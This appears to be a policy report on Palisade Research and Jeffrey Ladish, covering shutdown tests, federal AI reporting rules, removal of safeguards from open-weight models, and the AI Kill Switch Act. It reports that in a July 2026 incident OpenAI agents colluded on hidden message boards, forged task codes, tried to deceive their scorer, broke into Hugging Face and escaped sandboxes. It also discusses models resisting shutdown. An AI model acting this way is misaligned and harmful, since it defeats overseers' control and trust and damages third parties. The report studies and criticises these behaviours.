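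A lawmaker can therefore reasonably conclude that a capable model given a task may work around an attempt to stop it, and that clear instructions usually but not always prevent this. That justifies asking a company how it would halt an agent that ignored a request to stop. The evidence doesn't support telling constituents that today's AI wants to live, and Palisade's own staff say they don't consider current models dangerous in the way they fear most.

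Good behaviour in these tests also does not prove that a model won't resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a newer evaluation that can add a shutdown request to almost any agent task, acknowledges two limits. The evaluation would score an agent as fully compliant even if the agent had manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown. It also covers only goals that the testers supply, while an agent with unwanted goals picked up in training might resist harder. Palisade's design partly avoids the first problem because it puts the shutdown mechanism where the model can reach it, but it also covers only goals supplied by the testers.

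Palisade Research wrote that current behavioural research "mostly produces existence proofs" and explains less than Palisade would like about when and why models behave as they do. The models in its main shutdown study date from 2025, and their makers have released several others since. None of Palisade's experiments estimates how often agents doing ordinary work ignore or obstruct an order to stop. The companies that run those agents are better placed to find out because they have the logs.

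## What policies have Palisade and Jeffrey Ladish argued for?

Palisade's most detailed public policy proposals are about getting information from AI companies. Palisade made them in an October 2024 comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security, months before its chess and shutdown experiments made the group widely known. Ladish has discussed a wider range of policies in interviews, but those remarks are weaker evidence of what Palisade wants from government than a document it filed with an agency.

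### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

The bureau published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. A company would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ computational operations or planned to within six months. The same requirement would have applied to anyone acquiring or building a computing cluster with links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training threshold in about twelve days, although in real training runs clusters operate well below their theoretical speed.

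After a notification, the bureau would have sent the company questions about its training plans, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and what it had found in red-team testing (structured attempts to find a system's flaws). The company would have had 30 days to answer, and the bureau would have kept the answers confidential. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the paperwork would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. The proposal would not have stopped any company from training or releasing a model.

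Palisade Research responded on 11 October 2024 with five recommendations, two of which would have given the government a source of information besides companies' own filings. One was a channel, ideally anonymous and protected against retaliation, for employees to raise safety concerns or report that their employer had misled the bureau. Companies would have to confirm that their non-disclosure agreements didn't forbid such reports. Palisade suggested using the email address the bureau had chosen for companies' notifications, which is poorly suited to anonymous reports. The other recommendation was quarterly interviews, in which the bureau would pick employees from several teams and ask what their models could do and what worried them.

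Palisade also wanted companies to forecast when they or their competitors would build models with certain dangerous capabilities. It took its examples from the government's definition of a dual-use foundation model: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The comment therefore described loss of control in language the White House had already approved. A company might skew its forecast in its own favor, but officials could at least compare it later with what happened.

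The remaining recommendations were that companies submit a short summary form that non-experts could read, and that they report any major capability gain with imminent implications for national defence within five days. Under the quarterly schedule, a company that discovered such a gain just after filing could have waited almost three months to report it.

Other groups worried about AI risk shared some of these positions. The Future of Life Institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* also proposed a confidential channel for workers, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) suggested extra reports when something significant and unexpected happened. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents businesses, argued instead that the bureau hadn't justified quarterly reports and should ask for them once a year.

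None of these suggestions took effect. The rule was meant to carry out President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finalized the rule. The bureau had also relied on the Defense Production Act, which remained law, so a later administration could try again.

### Compute, capability and limits

The Center for Data Innovation, part of a technology policy think tank, raised a more basic objection to the rule, about its use of compute. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* argued that some models trained with a great deal of compute may pose little threat, while a smaller model that performs better could be far more dangerous. The center wanted thresholds based on performance, and noted that another part of the Commerce Department, the AI Safety Institute, had already drafted guidelines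 that assessed risk by capability.

The difficulty is that nobody can test a model before it exists. The bureau partly dealt with this by using compute to decide who must report and then asking about test results. The rule would still have missed a dangerous model trained below the threshold, and Palisade's five-day notice wouldn't have helped, because it applied only to companies the rule already covered. Palisade's own hacking study of May 2026 gives the critics some support, since a smaller, newer Qwen model succeeded more often than a larger one. Size isn't the same as training compute, but the result shows how quickly a fixed threshold can go out of date.

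Palisade's recommendations would not have changed the thresholds or capped anyone's compute. The posts Palisade Research lists up to February 2026 include no proposal for such a cap and none on AI chip exports. It came closest in December 2025, when it complained that the government had "almost no ability to impose limits" on systems that might escape human control, such as AI capable of improving itself with little human input. It planned to help policymakers draft proposals "so they're ready to respond when the situation demands it". This implies that Palisade thinks the government should be able to impose limits, but it does not specify what the limits would be or what would trigger them.

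### Open weights

Palisade's research supplies much of the case for caution about open weights, though the organization does not appear to have recommended a ban or a licensing scheme. Removing a model's safeguards was already cheap in the first Badllama project and had become almost trivial by July 2024. Palisade reported stripping the safety training from the smaller of two Llama 3 models in one minute and from the larger in 30 minutes, using a single graphics processor.

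Closed models are vulnerable too. In December 2024 Palisade removed the guardrails from OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose weights are private, by fine-tuning it on tainted data, an attack that had been known for a year. But OpenAI can respond by blocking an account or changing its fine-tuning service, whereas Meta can't take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes the same point about recall and proposes that developers open up a model in stages, according to how well they can demonstrate its safety.

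Ladish discussed open-source AI in November 2023 in the Center for Humane Technology's episode *The Promise and Peril of Open Source AI* (2023). He appeared with Elizabeth Seger, who had co-written a report on the risks and benefits of open-sourcing highly capable models. The episode contrasted the fear of catastrophe with the hope that open models would reduce the power of large technology companies.

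Open weights also let outsiders, including Palisade, study a model directly. In December 2025, Palisade said it was using open-weight models because it could read their full reasoning and alter their internal workings, which developers of closed models rarely allow. A strict ban on open weights would take away some of the models Palisade needs for its research on why models misbehave.

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights for the time being. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be, and recommended that the government monitor for growing risks. The agency was interested in marginal risk, the danger that open release adds beyond that of closed models and other existing technology.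 Badllama shows that the safeguards can be removed, but doesn't measure how much more harm someone could do with the resulting model than with a search engine. Ladish also discussed that comparison on AXRP in April 2024.

The argument has since become more urgent because open models are much better at hacking. In 2025 the best of them were six to ten months behind closed models in cyber skills, according to the UK AI Security Institute, which later put the gap at four to seven months. The Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation*, which reports that finding, adds that the White House planned to extend its voluntary testing framework to open-weight models once they reached the frontier. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed an open letter in favour of open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* summarises their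 side's argument that criminals will get such models regardless and that defenders can use them too. The essay also reports finding nobody who would admit to leading the opposition to open weights.

Anthropic, often suspected of wanting a ban, wrote in July 2026 that it had never advocated one. It called for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and for keeping powerful chips away from authoritarian governments. Palisade's findings fit the call for testing reasonably well, provided the testers first remove the safeguards, as an attacker would. Palisade doesn't seem to have said whether it would support mandatory testing.

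### Ladish's case about losing control

Ladish has been concerned about AI takeover since Palisade's beginnings. When he appeared on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast in 2023, the show notes described Palisade as studying AI's offensive abilities to understand "the risk of losing control to AI systems forever".

By February 2025 Ladish had an example of a model misbehaving without anyone telling it to. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Why AIs Misbehave and How We Could Lose Control* (2025), recorded around the release of the chess study, he discussed why AI systems can be brilliant at one task and foolish at another, how people might lose control of them, and why an AI would turn against people. The podcast directory Castbox's page for a repeat broadcast, *Reward Hacking by Reasoning Models & Loss of Control Scenarios*, lists a moratorium on AI with "dangerous strategic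 capabilities" among possible precautions. That would go well beyond anything in the Commerce comment. But the phrase comes from an episode summary, not a quotation from Ladish, so it is weak evidence that he called for a moratorium.

In December 2025, Palisade Research wrote that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt and correct. It argued that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good motives as models get better at recognising tests, because a model might behave well only when it is being watched. It also said that a model able to spread copies of itself would be much harder to shut down, that companies are trying to build AI researchers that need no human help, and that the government has little capacity to judge the danger.

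Palisade had experiments to support the first of these steps, and Anthropic's and Apollo's work gave some support to the second. The whole argument still depends on a forecast that future systems will combine these traits with far greater ability. At about the same time, in December 2025, Palisade's staff said they didn't consider current models dangerous in the way they feared most.

### The July 2026 incident and the TMZ interview

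Nine months later, on 17 September 2026, Ladish sounded much more alarmed on *TMZ Live*, a celebrity news programme. TMZ's *A.I. Expert Jeffrey Ladish Compares Rogue Bots to 'Jurassic Park' Raptors* (2026) reports that he claimed thousands of agents had broken into internal systems and taken hundreds of passwords and other sensitive information. He also described agents that had set up secret message boards, named themselves, formed pecking orders and worked together to get out of their sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test them.

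Much of this matches what happened at OpenAI that summer. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a combined six days at the company reading transcripts. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traced the trouble to ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks on which OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI had accidentally made some of the tasks impossible. On 8 July, agents looking for a way to cheat found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used it as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

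Within hours the agents had worked out how to forge the secret codes that proved a task was complete. But they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a forged code, so they looked for ways to fool it. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day another agent ran code on the company's servers. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack.

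The message boards were real, and the agents had names, mostly derived from their tasks. One agent, called PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents recruited others to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances of passing. "Pecking order" is a fair nickname for this, although Wijk and colleagues also describe agents duplicating work and coming into conflict.

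The figure of "thousands" is harder to support. The investigators' numbers for the Hugging Face attack are much lower, but the investigators did not examine the break-ins to OpenAI's own systems, which Ladish may have had in mind. OpenAI's researchers described those break-ins at the Black Hat security conference in August. According to the Center for AI Safety, agents had been leaving messages for each other since May, and some gained administrative privileges inside the company. OpenAI discovered this only after the agents' changes caused an outage on 4 July. Anthropic and Meta later reported that their models had also escaped test environments. Neither the investigators' report nor the newsletter mentions hundreds of passwords. Ladish could have been adding up several incidents or using information that came out later, but TMZ's short paraphrase doesn't give the source of his numbers.

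TMZ also left out why the agents did it. They were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found that they tried to doctor transcripts to mislead the automated scorer, with no sign in their reasoning that they wanted to deceive people. This supports Palisade's view that the danger comes from models pushing past obstacles to complete a task. But that view, which fits the single model in the shutdown experiment, doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own tasks, sabotaging their runs to gather information for the others. It also doesn't explain why many agents that recognised the attack was unethical joined it anyway, out of a general inclination to help their "peers".

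The interview does not necessarily contradict what Palisade's staff said in December 2025. They were talking about older models and about permanent loss of control, whereas OpenAI did eventually stop these agents. But in this incident, agents did real damage to an outside company during a test that nobody had designed to provoke rebellion, so Ladish had good reason to be more worried than before. He told TMZ that companies could slow down but were still working towards systems that build smarter AI. OpenAI had announced that it was slowing research and tightening security, though it still intended to release its next model.

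The incident is also a test of Palisade's 2024 proposal for notice within five days. If the outage on 4 July had triggered the requirement, OpenAI would have had to tell the government by 9 July, two days before the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers. But Palisade's wording covered gains in capability, and a company could have argued that an internal security breach wasn't one. The five days also couldn't have started in May, when the agents began leaving messages, because nobody at OpenAI had noticed them.

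### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and to report incidents and preserve records. Politico's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* (2026) gives the threshold for large developers as $500 million in revenue from such technology. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm.

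The sponsors presented the bill as a response to the OpenAI incident, but they had started work on it earlier. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models as the cause.

Palisade doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the bill. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, names several supporters, including ControlAI, the AI Policy Network and Americans for Responsible Innovation, but not Palisade. In the announcement, a Future of Life Institute representative said that models in controlled tests had tried to avoid being shut down, but didn't say who ran the tests. Palisade's research suggests that the bill's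 subject is important, but a group could accept every result and still object to giving the government this power.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. A shutdown requirement would also work much better for closed models than for open ones, because developers can't switch off copies running on other people's computers.
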